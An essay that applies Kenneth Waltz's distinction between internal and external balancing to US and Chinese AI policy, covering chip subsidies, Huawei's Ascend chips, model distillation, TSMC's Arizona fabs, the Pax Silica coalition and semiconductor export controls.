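# Internal and external balancing in national AI strategies

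## Waltz's two ways of balancing

In international relations theory, balancing means offsetting the power of a stronger rival. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz divided it into two kinds in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A state balances internally when it increases its own economic, military or technical capability. It balances externally when it strengthens its own alliance or weakens the opposing one. Governments now do both with artificial intelligence. They balance internally by paying for chip factories and data centres at home, and externally by forming coalitions that share advanced chips or use export controls to keep those chips from a rival. Waltz wrote about armies, economies and nuclear weapons, and few published studies apply his distinction directly to AI.

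His book is the founding text of neorealism, a school that explains the behaviour of states mainly by the distribution of power among them and much less by their leaders or forms of government.

### Self-help and dependence

Waltz's argument begins with the absence of a world government. Unlike a citizen, who can call the police, a state under attack has no higher authority to turn to, and other states help only if they choose to. Waltz calls this a self-help system, in which each state must provide for its own security. He needs to assume only that states want to survive and that any of them may use force, not that leaders are aggressive. Two decades later, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz (2000) still held that international politics was a self-help arena, although nuclear weapons had changed how some states protect themselves.

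The same condition makes states wary of trade. The more a country specialises, the richer it and its partners can become, but the more it relies on others for the goods it has stopped making. Waltz argues that states try to control what they depend on or to depend on less (1979, around p. 106). In letters published with Rosato and colleagues in *International Security* in 2018, the political scientist Davide Fiammenghi breaks Waltz's remarks into the hypotheses that states care more about relative than absolute gains, pursue self-sufficiency, and project power abroad to control the resources they need. Small and ill-endowed states are an exception, since self-sufficiency would cost them too much. Continent-sized states have less reason to project power because they need less from outside.

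Waltz divides the means of balancing into internal and external efforts (p. 118). Internal efforts are moves to increase economic capability, increase military strength or develop clever strategies. External efforts are moves to strengthen and enlarge one's own alliance or to "weaken and shrink an ...". Internal balancing therefore includes more than arms spending. Building a steel industry counts, and so does writing a better war plan for the same number of troops.

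Summaries of the theory often reduce external balancing to making allies, dropping the second half of the definition. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, write of "external balancing via alliance formation". Morrow (1993), in *Arms versus allies*, likewise describes two ways for nations to increase their security, building arms and forming alliances. Yet a state can also improve its position by taking a partner away from its rival, even if it gains no soldiers or allies itself.

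Political scientists call such moves wedge strategies, which CNA (2022), an American research organisation, defines as efforts to weaken, dissolve or prevent opposing alliances. CNA examined six cases of Chinese and Russian statecraft against US alliances and found that both governments at first preferred rewards but often resorted to coercion and subversion. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, concentrates on selective accommodation, a gentler method in which a state makes concessions to a lesser opponent to keep it out of the main opponent's camp. Britain tried this with Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy still entered the war on Germany's side in 1940. Germany tried it with the Soviet Union in 1939 and secured a pact. Only the British attempt was balancing, because Germany was trying to stop others from balancing against it, whether they then stood aside or bandwagoned (joined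 the more threatening side).

### Two powers and many

Waltz argues that a state's reliance on allies depends on the number of great powers. A system with two is bipolar, and a system with more than two is multipolar. Because he counts powers rather than blocs, he treats Europe in 1914 as multipolar. It had two armed camps, but each contained several great powers whose choices could decide a war. The Cold War was bipolar despite the many allies on each side.

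Waltz compares the two ways of balancing on pages 163 to 170. In a multipolar system, a great power that has fallen behind can make up the deficit by gaining an ally, but it can lose its safety just as fast when an ally leaves. Great powers therefore put much of their effort into making and keeping alliances and breaking up those of others. An ally worth having is also strong enough to have its own plans. Allies usually share a fear but disagree once they must decide what they want to achieve, so a joint strategy among near equals is always a compromise. Waltz adds that the freedom to change allies makes strategy rigid, because a state looking for allies must shape its policy to please them.

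Alliances also tempt their members to free-ride. When one state threatens several others, each may hope that another will stop it, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union each had reason to hope in the 1930s. A partner may also defect, a danger that scholars of alliances call abandonment. They call a third danger entrapment, in which a great power that cannot do without its ally has to follow that ally into quarrels it would not have chosen. Germany had to join Austria-Hungary's war in 1914 because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe.

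When there are only two great powers, no third state is big enough to close a gap between them, so each has to build up its own strength rather than rely on diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted their allies' bases and troops, but neither depended on them for survival. Waltz judged that the balance between the two hardly changed when France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 or when China broke with Moscow.

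This is the basis of his contrast between alliances of equals and alliances of unequals. Among equals, one member's defection endangers the rest, which gives each member leverage over the others. In an alliance of unequals, the leader welcomes the smaller members' contributions but can manage without them, and it need not worry much about their loyalty because they have few alternatives. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 without American consent, the United States opposed them and put financial pressure on Britain, yet kept the alliance. Germany could not have treated Austria-Hungary this way in 1914.

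Waltz concludes that internal balancing is "more reliable and precise" than external balancing. It is more reliable because a state that depends on its own capability does not risk an ally changing sides. It is more precise because a government makes smaller errors when it compares its own strength with one rival's than when it estimates the strength and loyalty of two coalitions. He concedes that two powers with only each other to watch tend to overreact. He considers this a lesser evil than the miscalculation common in multipolar systems, since overreaction leads to extra spending and limited wars. Great powers in a multipolar system still need allies, and Waltz restated in 2000 that they rely both on their own efforts and on the alliances they may make.

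### An example in units of capability

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. State A leads a coalition with 60 units of capability, 45 of its own and 15 from its partner D. Its rival B has 20, and C, which belongs to neither side, has 15. In this example, a coalition's capability is the sum of its members' capabilities.

| B's move | A's side | B's side | What the result depends on |
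|---|---|---|---|
| No move | 60 | 20 | |
| B doubles its own capability | 60 | 40 | B's resources, enough time, and A's failure to grow |
| B allies with C | 60 | 35 | C's willingness to fight |
| B allies with C, and C defects | 60 | 20 | |
| B detaches D from A | 45 | 20 | D's price, and A's counter-offer |

Doubling brings B closest to A, and no other state has to agree to it. But it takes time, and A can also grow during that time. If A raises its own 45 units by half, its side has 82.5 units. The gap then grows from 40 units to 42.5, even though A's advantage falls from 3:1 to about 2:1.

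The alliance with C could raise B's strength from 20 to 35 as soon as the two sign. If B thinks C will honour its promise with probability *p*, B's expected strength is 20 + 15*p*, which is 30 when *p* is two-thirds. But in a war B will have either 35 or 20, and it must plan without knowing which.

Detaching D from A adds nothing to B's strength, but it cuts the gap to 25 units, just as a loyal C would. D would also have to do less than C would as an ally, because D only has to stay neutral. However, to secure that neutrality, B must offer D more than A does or threaten it more effectively, and A has more than twice B's resources.

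The example also shows how equal and unequal alliances differ. D supplies a quarter of A's side, while C would supply more than two-fifths of B's. A can risk disciplining D because it would still outweigh B by more than two to one if D left. B has to keep C satisfied because without C it is back at 20. If C and D had one unit each, the case would be close to Waltz's bipolar one, because an alliance with C would only take B from 20 to 21, and B could improve its position substantially only by building.

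Simple addition understates D's importance if D makes a component that A's other 45 units cannot work without. D then occupies a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that a buyer cannot readily replace them, and A would lose far more than 15 units if D left. Waltz's remarks about dependence fit such a partner better than his remarks about unequal alliances do.

### Arms and allies since 1816

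Parent and Rosato argued for a stronger preference for internal balancing than Waltz had, and tested it against two centuries of great-power history. They count as self-help only what a state does for itself, which means arming when others arm and copying competitors' successful military practices. This excludes alliances, which are help from others. They therefore expect great powers to balance internally as a routine and externally only under the pressure of war, though sometimes not even then.

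In one of the letters by Fiammenghi and colleagues, Parent and Rosato report that great powers reacted routinely and promptly to others' military buildups and innovations about 80 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1990. Over the same period, they found only six clear-cut examples of external balancing, five of them in wartime. Even powers that formed alliances generally doubted the reliability of both their own allies and their opponents' allies.

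Most of those years were multipolar, so the result is stronger than Waltz's argument required. He expected states in a multipolar system to use alliances alongside their own efforts, but on this evidence they seldom did so in peacetime. Parent and Rosato cite pages 167 and 168 of his book for the view that internal balancing should be more common. However, that passage compares bipolar and multipolar systems, and the general claim is more theirs than his. Their tally is also narrower than his definitions because it covers military responses but not economic ones. Since they treat external balancing as forming alliances, an attempt to break one up, such as Britain's efforts to win over Italy, would not count.

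Kevin Narizny, whose 2017 critique of recent realist scholarship prompted the letters, does not dispute the 80 per cent figure, but he denies that it settles the argument between realism and liberalism. In this field, liberalism means explaining foreign policy by the preferences of the social groups behind a government. Narizny argues that a theory of foreign policy has to explain how states respond to threats and also how they define their interests, including what moves them to expand and why they value different kinds of influence. He allows that Parent and Rosato may be right about the cases they studied, but says their research design leaves these deeper questions unanswered.

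Another exchange in the letters concerns coalition-building. Jeffrey Taliaferro, Steven Lobell and Norrin Ripsman, three defenders of realism, point out that states as different as Australia and Pakistan joined the US "war on terror" after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they attribute this to pressure from the international system. Narizny replies that the United States won Australia's support by persuasion and Pakistan's with massive foreign aid, because the two states wanted different things. His objection barely weakens the finding about how often great powers arm, but it matters more for external balancing, where the preferences of a C or a D decide the outcome.

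In 1993, Morrow had already explained the choice between arming and allying partly by governments' preferences. Arming shifts economic resources to the military, and gaining an ally requires a government to abandon interests that conflict with the ally's. Either course provokes domestic opposition, which the government must weigh against the security it would gain. Morrow's central case is the response of Austria and France to the unification of Germany in the 1860s. Both faced Prussia, and theories based on neorealism predict that they should have allied. They armed separately because this provoked less domestic opposition in each country than an alliance would have. To ally, they would have had to settle their differences over Italy, where Austria held Venetia until 1866. Prussia defeated Austria that year and, with its German allies, defeated France in 1870–71. Morrow notes that his argument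 is not neorealist, since neorealists hold that a state's position in the system induces its preferences.

Arms and alliances also differ in speed and certainty. A state needs years to build up its arms, but it controls what its factories produce. It can sign a treaty in weeks, but it learns what the treaty is worth only when war comes. French rearmament shows how much a delay can matter. Figures that Morrow cites put French military spending at 8.2 per cent of national income in 1938 and 22.8 per cent in 1939, the year the war began. The French military would not tell the politicians in 1938 that it was ready to fight, but was willing to in 1939. In the invented example, B should seek an alliance with C if it expects war next year and should build arms if it has ten years. The same reasoning may explain why five of Parent and Rosato's six cases occurred in wartime, when a state that has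 neglected its arms no longer has time to catch up.

The uncertainty also varies from one ally to another. Some earlier studies found that states with allies spend less on their militaries, while others found that they spend more. In *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, Digiuseppe and Poast (2016) argue that the findings conflict because earlier work neglected the ally's form of government. They argue that democracies are highly credible allies, so a state allied with one can confidently reduce its own arms, while a state allied with a non-democracy cannot.

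## Building AI and chip capability at home

To balance internally in AI, a state has to turn money into compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, and compute into models that people use. Companies do most of this work, and no country can yet do all of it alone.

### From chip design to working models

Engineers first use specialised software to design a chip. A fabrication plant, or fab, then prints the design onto silicon wafers with machines that only a few companies make. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one part. Data centres connect thousands of these parts and supply them with power and cooling. Developers train models in these data centres and later run them there for users.

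| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Leads, in both chips and design software | Designs its own AI chips, but still relies partly on American software |
| Chipmaking equipment | Makes many types, but buys advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands | Makes a growing range, but cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines |
| Fabrication | Has Intel's plants and TSMC's in Arizona, but buys most advanced chips from Taiwan | Makes advanced chips with older machines, in smaller numbers |
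| Memory and packaging | Has one large memory maker, Micron, and buys the rest mainly from South Korea; relies on Taiwan for packaging | Is developing its own high-bandwidth memory, with uneven quality |
| Data centres and power | Has the most compute, but power is scarce in places | Has plenty of power, but too few good chips |
| Models and use | Has the strongest models | Has the best open-weight models (which anyone can download), some months behind |

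*Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), by the US Congressional Research Service, reports that US companies lead in chip design and in much of the equipment used to make chips, but that the country's share of world fabrication capacity fell from about 37 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent in 2022. Taiwan and South Korea built much of the new capacity in those years.

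China's main difficulty is lithography, the printing of circuits with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States can buy these machines, but export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses an older type of machine that needs more passes over each wafer, which raises costs and spoils more chips.

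### American subsidies and private data centres

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the chip industry. Of this, $39 billion was for building and equipping plants and $11 billion for research under the Department of Commerce. Most of the rest went to defence projects. The act also created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of the cost of a new plant. Congress raised it to 35 per cent in 2025, but only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026 qualify.

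By mid-July 2026, Commerce had awarded 24 companies about $31.7 billion for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a review by the US government's audit office. It had paid out only $13.1 billion by April, because companies normally receive the money only after reaching milestones such as installing equipment. Intel is an exception. In August 2025 the government exchanged Intel's grants for a 9.9 per cent stake and dropped its remaining milestones, so payments to Intel no longer show that a plant has made progress.

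Much of the construction is still under way. The news site MeriTalk reported that an earlier GAO review found one of what were then 40 projects complete in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service gives expected completion dates as late as October 2033. Commerce has also cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion. The cancelled programmes were meant to help develop the next manufacturing processes, while the new plants add capacity using existing ones. GAO warns that without a detailed plan to replace the programmes, the United States may stay reliant on other countries.

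The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers the later stages. It recommends faster permits for data centres, fabs and power plants, a stronger electricity grid, and wider use of AI in government. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) describe the plan as an outline of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages, and argue that the country still lacks a comprehensive strategy. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) count only two mentions of China in the plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", and complain that it lacks a geopolitical perspective. In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, Christopher Cytera (2026) describes a wider change in Washington's policy, from subsidies for chip manufacturers to support for everything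 that AI computing requires.

Private spending is far larger than any of these programmes. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft forecast combined capital spending of more than $600 billion for the year, most of it for data centres. That is over fifteen times what the CHIPS Act set aside for plants over five years. But companies can build less than they announce. In January 2025 Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, promised $500 billion of AI infrastructure. Dodge and Hochberg wrote in July 2026 that its spending lagged well behind that promise.

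### Chinese state funds and Huawei's chips

China funds its chip industry largely by buying shares in it. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The third round was worth about $47 billion, somewhat more than the CHIPS Act's funding for plants. The two sums are not directly comparable because the Big Fund expects a return on its shares, and Chinese firms also receive local subsidies and cheap loans. The US government moved towards China's approach when it took a stake in Intel.

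In its recommendations for China's current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies that the country still buys abroad. A separate policy from August 2025, "AI Plus", concerns the use of AI and aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

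Huawei, a telecommunications company that also designs the Ascend series of AI chips, is central to this effort. It publishes no production totals, but Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that it planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reports in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI attributes the gap to chips, since Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

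Huawei's chips also vary in quality. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), Shan and Patel tested an Ascend 950 and reported that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet the target specification. Nvidia also sells its imperfect processors as lesser models, but Huawei has to sort its memory as well, and it pairs weak memory with weak processors. This saves parts it would otherwise discard, but it means chips sold under one name can differ in performance.

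On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek announced that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its model V4.1 Flash, and it released the software that makes this possible. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the median user waited 277 milliseconds for a response to begin, and text then arrived at about 138 tokens (word fragments) a second. The requests were long, averaging about 98,000 tokens.

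The system had already processed and stored 97.2 per cent of that input, so most of it needed little new work, according to *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Each chip took in about 930,000 input tokens a second counting the stored ones, but only about 26,000 without them. The lower figure is the better guide to what the hardware can do, but DeepSeek's announcement is still good evidence that Huawei's chips can support a large commercial service.

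The announcement concerns running a finished model. Training a new one requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a failure in one can interrupt the rest. Analysts cited by the finance portal 中财网, in *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), expect Ascend chips to serve users, freeing Nvidia's for developing models. Shan and Patel are more optimistic and think DeepSeek will rely primarily on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. They say the companies work together because DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove its chips.

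### Distillation as imitation

Chinese developers can also make up for scarce compute by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This can pass on skills that the stronger model's maker spent heavily to produce. Developers everywhere use the technique, often on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

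In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already answered the charge in talks that July, reportedly by defending distillation as a standard technique. The method is standard, but the companies may still have broken their suppliers' terms.

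Sources also disagree about how much the practice has helped. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on the outputs of Western models, but they offer no evidence and say that an AI model largely wrote that part of their paper.

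Waltz's list of internal efforts includes "clever strategies", which in his sense make better use of the means a state already has. DeepSeek's software for Huawei's chips fits this description better than distillation does, because it gets more work out of the same hardware. Distillation gives a developer a better model, and is closer to the imitation Waltz discusses elsewhere in his book, where he expects competing states to copy the military innovations of the most capable one. Parent and Rosato also count copying as a form of self-help, although they had armies in mind.

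Distillation also leaves the imitator dependent on its rival. A state that has copied a rival's rifle can go on making it, but a developer that wants to keep up through distillation needs access to each new model. The rival can make distillation harder by closing accounts or limiting what its models reveal. Unless the state organises or encourages the copying, the companies may be doing it only to compete with one another.

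### Foreign firms in national plans

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is the most prominent builder in the American programme. It initially committed $65 billion, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the commitment covers 12 facilities for making and packaging chips. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, President Trump gave the total as $365 billion. The company corrected this to $265 billion, as GeekRadar reported in *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

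Only one of those fabs is making chips in volume so far, and it has produced 4-nanometre chips since late 2024 (a smaller number denotes a newer process). The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that the fab's yields, the share of chips that are usable, are comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production at the second fab in the second half of 2027, nearly five years after its plants in Taiwan did so in late 2022. The third fab should produce 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade, and the fifth has no public date.

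Packaging is another gap. TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, and until such plants open, many advanced processors made in Phoenix will have to be shipped across the Pacific to be packaged. Even after TSMC completes the fabs it had announced by 2025, about 70 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be outside Arizona, according to figures from TrendForce, a market research firm.

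These plants make the United States less exposed to a war or blockade around Taiwan. They do not give the country TSMC's knowledge, because the company develops its new processes in Taiwan and decides when to move them. In Waltz's terms, the United States has brought part of what it depends on within its borders but still depends on TSMC.

Japan is pursuing two chip projects that take different approaches. One is in Kumamoto, where the government offered up to ¥476 billion for a first plant that TSMC controls and in which Sony, Denso and Toyota hold minority shares. The plant makes older types of chip for uses such as cars and image sensors. TrendForce reports that it began volume production in late 2024 with very good yields. Japan thus gained working capacity quickly from a company that had built such plants before.

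Rapidus, by contrast, is a Japanese company. Eight firms, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027. They put in only ¥7.3 billion at first, while the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by 2025. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will have its own advanced chipmaker, though one that started with a process from the American company IBM and EUV machines from ASML. No Japanese company has mass-produced chips this advanced, so Rapidus is a much riskier investment than Kumamoto. Both projects need friendly governments to keep allowing the sale of tools and know-how, so this internal balancing depends partly on external ties.

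### Investment for profit

Waltz's theory is about states, and he gives no rule for deciding when a company's investment counts as balancing. One workable test, extending his definition, is whether the investment would have been smaller, later or in a different place if the rival had been weaker. A fab built purely for profit still adds to the country's capability, but it is not evidence for Waltz's prediction that states will respond to rivals.

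TSMC is building on this scale largely because of its customers. TrendForce reported that the company does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but that in April 2026 it announced an expansion of 3-nanometre production because of demand for AI. The new capacity is in Taiwan as well as Arizona. TSMC had also brought forward production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 because American clients urged it to, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

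Government policy had more influence on where companies built. TSMC had delayed that fab in January 2024, partly because it did not know what subsidy it would receive. The Congressional Research Service also cites a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that found chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the CHIPS Act. Both suggest that public money changed companies' plans. However, TSMC's $6.6 billion award is now 2.5 per cent of its pledge, down from 10 per cent of the original $65 billion, and cannot account for most of the increase. Commerce credits a January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan, and Trump has said that tariffs work better than subsidies. The effect of either policy is hard to separate from that of the surge in demand.

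Even when policy changed where a company built a plant, competition with China was only one of the motives. In the 2021 debate over the subsidies, members of Congress cited Chinese competition, the chip shortages of the pandemic, and the need for a secure supply of chips for weapons. Only the part of the effort that responds to China counts as balancing against it.

American data centres are even harder to count as internal balancing. The Associated Press noted in *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026) that Trump describes AI as a race with China, but Amazon and Microsoft would want to sell AI services whatever China did. The state contributes only what its permits, power policy and tax breaks add. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, argues that the credit has become a subsidy for data centres and the AI buildout and that Congress should let it expire. If companies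 would have bought the same equipment anyway, the credit has cost the Treasury money without adding any capability.

The Chinese case passes the test more easily. DeepSeek has put scarce engineers to work on chips of uneven quality because it cannot buy all the Nvidia chips it needs. *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (凤凰网, 2026) dates the shift toward domestic chips to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a list of companies that need a licence to buy American technology. DeepSeek may still be acting for profit, since Huawei's chips are the best it can get in quantity, but they are the best available because of American policy. China set up the Big Fund before that policy, in 2014, when its companies could still buy most chips freely. This fits Waltz's expectation that large states try to reduce their dependence before anyone exploits it.

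## Coalitions that share chips and withhold them

No country makes every part of an advanced AI chip, so governments need partners both to get more compute and to keep it from a rival. A coalition can pool supply by giving its members better access to chips, equipment, minerals and investment. It can also deny a rival the inputs it needs to build capability. Pooling is usually profitable for members because they sell to each other, while denial requires them to give up sales.

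### Pax Silica

The largest American-led coalition, Pax Silica, is mainly for pooling resources. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

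The *Pax Silica Declaration* creates no legal obligations. Its signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but set no quotas, deadlines or penalties. They promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, a loose form of pooling. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each government keeps control of its own exports. Nothing in the declaration gives Pax Silica the power to enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, although some observers called it a "club" whose insiders could do so (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

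Pax Silica grew quickly at its second summit, in Washington in June 2026. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, names nine new signatories: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after the summit, and mentions criticism that the group is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. Thirty-five economies also signed a separate statement on AI, but signing it did not make a country part of the supply coalition. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

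Pax Silica has little confirmed funding. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, less than 1 per cent of what the CHIPS Act set aside for plants. In June it promised $50 million for a system to speed trusted shipments of AI goods, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved, how much the department had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama award.

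On 15 November 2026 ten members, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration. It is closer to denial because the signatories agree to work together against illicit transfers of sensitive technologies, which they define to include materials and know-how. They also propose five working groups, including one on technology security. But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no trade bans or treaty obligations, and 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that the members have no common list of controlled goods.

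The ten signatories did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC. 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the Dutch, German and Swedish governments and the European Commission were likely to sign within days, although some EU members feared that Washington's rules were too broad and would limit their own technology policy. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive groups in AI.

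Access to chips still depends on American licences. In November 2025, before Pax Silica existed, the US Department of Commerce authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee supply either. In June 2026 India, already a member, was seeking American assurances against sudden cutoffs of AI technology. So far Pax Silica has strengthened the American side mainly by making later deals easier.

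### How American export controls work

The United States built its system for withholding chips separately, through export controls, which ban or require a licence for selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting to China any AI chips above certain performance thresholds, or equipment for its most advanced chip factories. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping those factories, even if the work involved no American goods.

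Companies redesigned chips to stay within the thresholds. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia kept the processing performance of its A100 but cut the data rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the data-rate test, which brought the A800 under the export controls.

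The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad. It can apply to a foreign product if the manufacturer made it directly with American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment is a product of American technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. Neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States, but TSMC's plants contain American machines, so TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. A company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of the machines, parts and software it needs to operate.

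Commerce had already used a version of this rule against Huawei in May 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that month. But the rule works only if the manufacturer knows who its customer is. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that TSMC later made more than two million Ascend processor dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf.

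Washington has also loosened the controls. In December 2025 it allowed approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* interprets this to mean that the United States now concentrates on staying at the frontier and no longer considers it essential to slow its competitors.

Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which gave them computing power without any chips being exported to China. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States will therefore let some Chinese companies buy H200s while restricting their access to better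 chips abroad.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Since China's best models are largely open-weight, the draft would deny rivals little at first, but it would give Beijing a legal basis for withholding future models.

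### Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

American law alone could not keep advanced equipment from China. The October 2022 rules stopped American companies from supplying advanced Chinese fabs, but at the time Commerce did not apply the foreign direct product rule to most foreign chipmaking equipment. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron could have replaced some of the American machines. No American company makes advanced lithography machines. ASML and, to a lesser extent, Japan's Nikon make immersion machines, an older type than EUV that SMIC uses to produce its best chips.

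The Dutch government had withheld a licence for EUV sales to China since 2019. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict more equipment. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect that July, and the Dutch began requiring licences for exports of ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Chinese fabs stockpiled equipment in the meantime. According to ASML's annual report, China accounted for 36 per cent of its sales in 2024.

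In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, including memory made in South Korea, which helps explain why Huawei now has to develop its own.

### Is denial a form of balancing?

Waltz's external efforts include moves to weaken and shrink an opposing alliance, but export controls may not belong among them. In the invented case of A and B, A's side has 60 units of capability and plans to reach 80 through construction at home, while B has 20. If B withholds an input that A needs, A's side still grows, but only to 70.

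Denial slows a rival's internal balancing but doesn't shrink its coalition. B has kept ten units from A's side, so the gap between them is 50 units instead of 60, but no member has left A's alliance, which is ten units stronger than when it started. If B had instead detached D, which contributes 15 units, A's side would have fallen to 45 at once and reached 65 after the planned growth.

B may also be able to practise denial alone, if it is the only state that makes the missing input. B then loses sales. If those sales would have added three units to B's capability, B gives up three units to reduce A's capability by ten. If other states also make the input, B has to persuade them to withhold it, and that effort depends on its alliances.

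The October 2022 chip controls are poor evidence of external balancing because Washington imposed them alone. The 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan is better evidence because the United States had to organise a coalition. If "weaken" in the definition covered any harm to the leader of an opposing alliance, sabotaging a rival's factory would count as external balancing even if the rival had no allies, and readers could no longer tell from the term how a state had acted.

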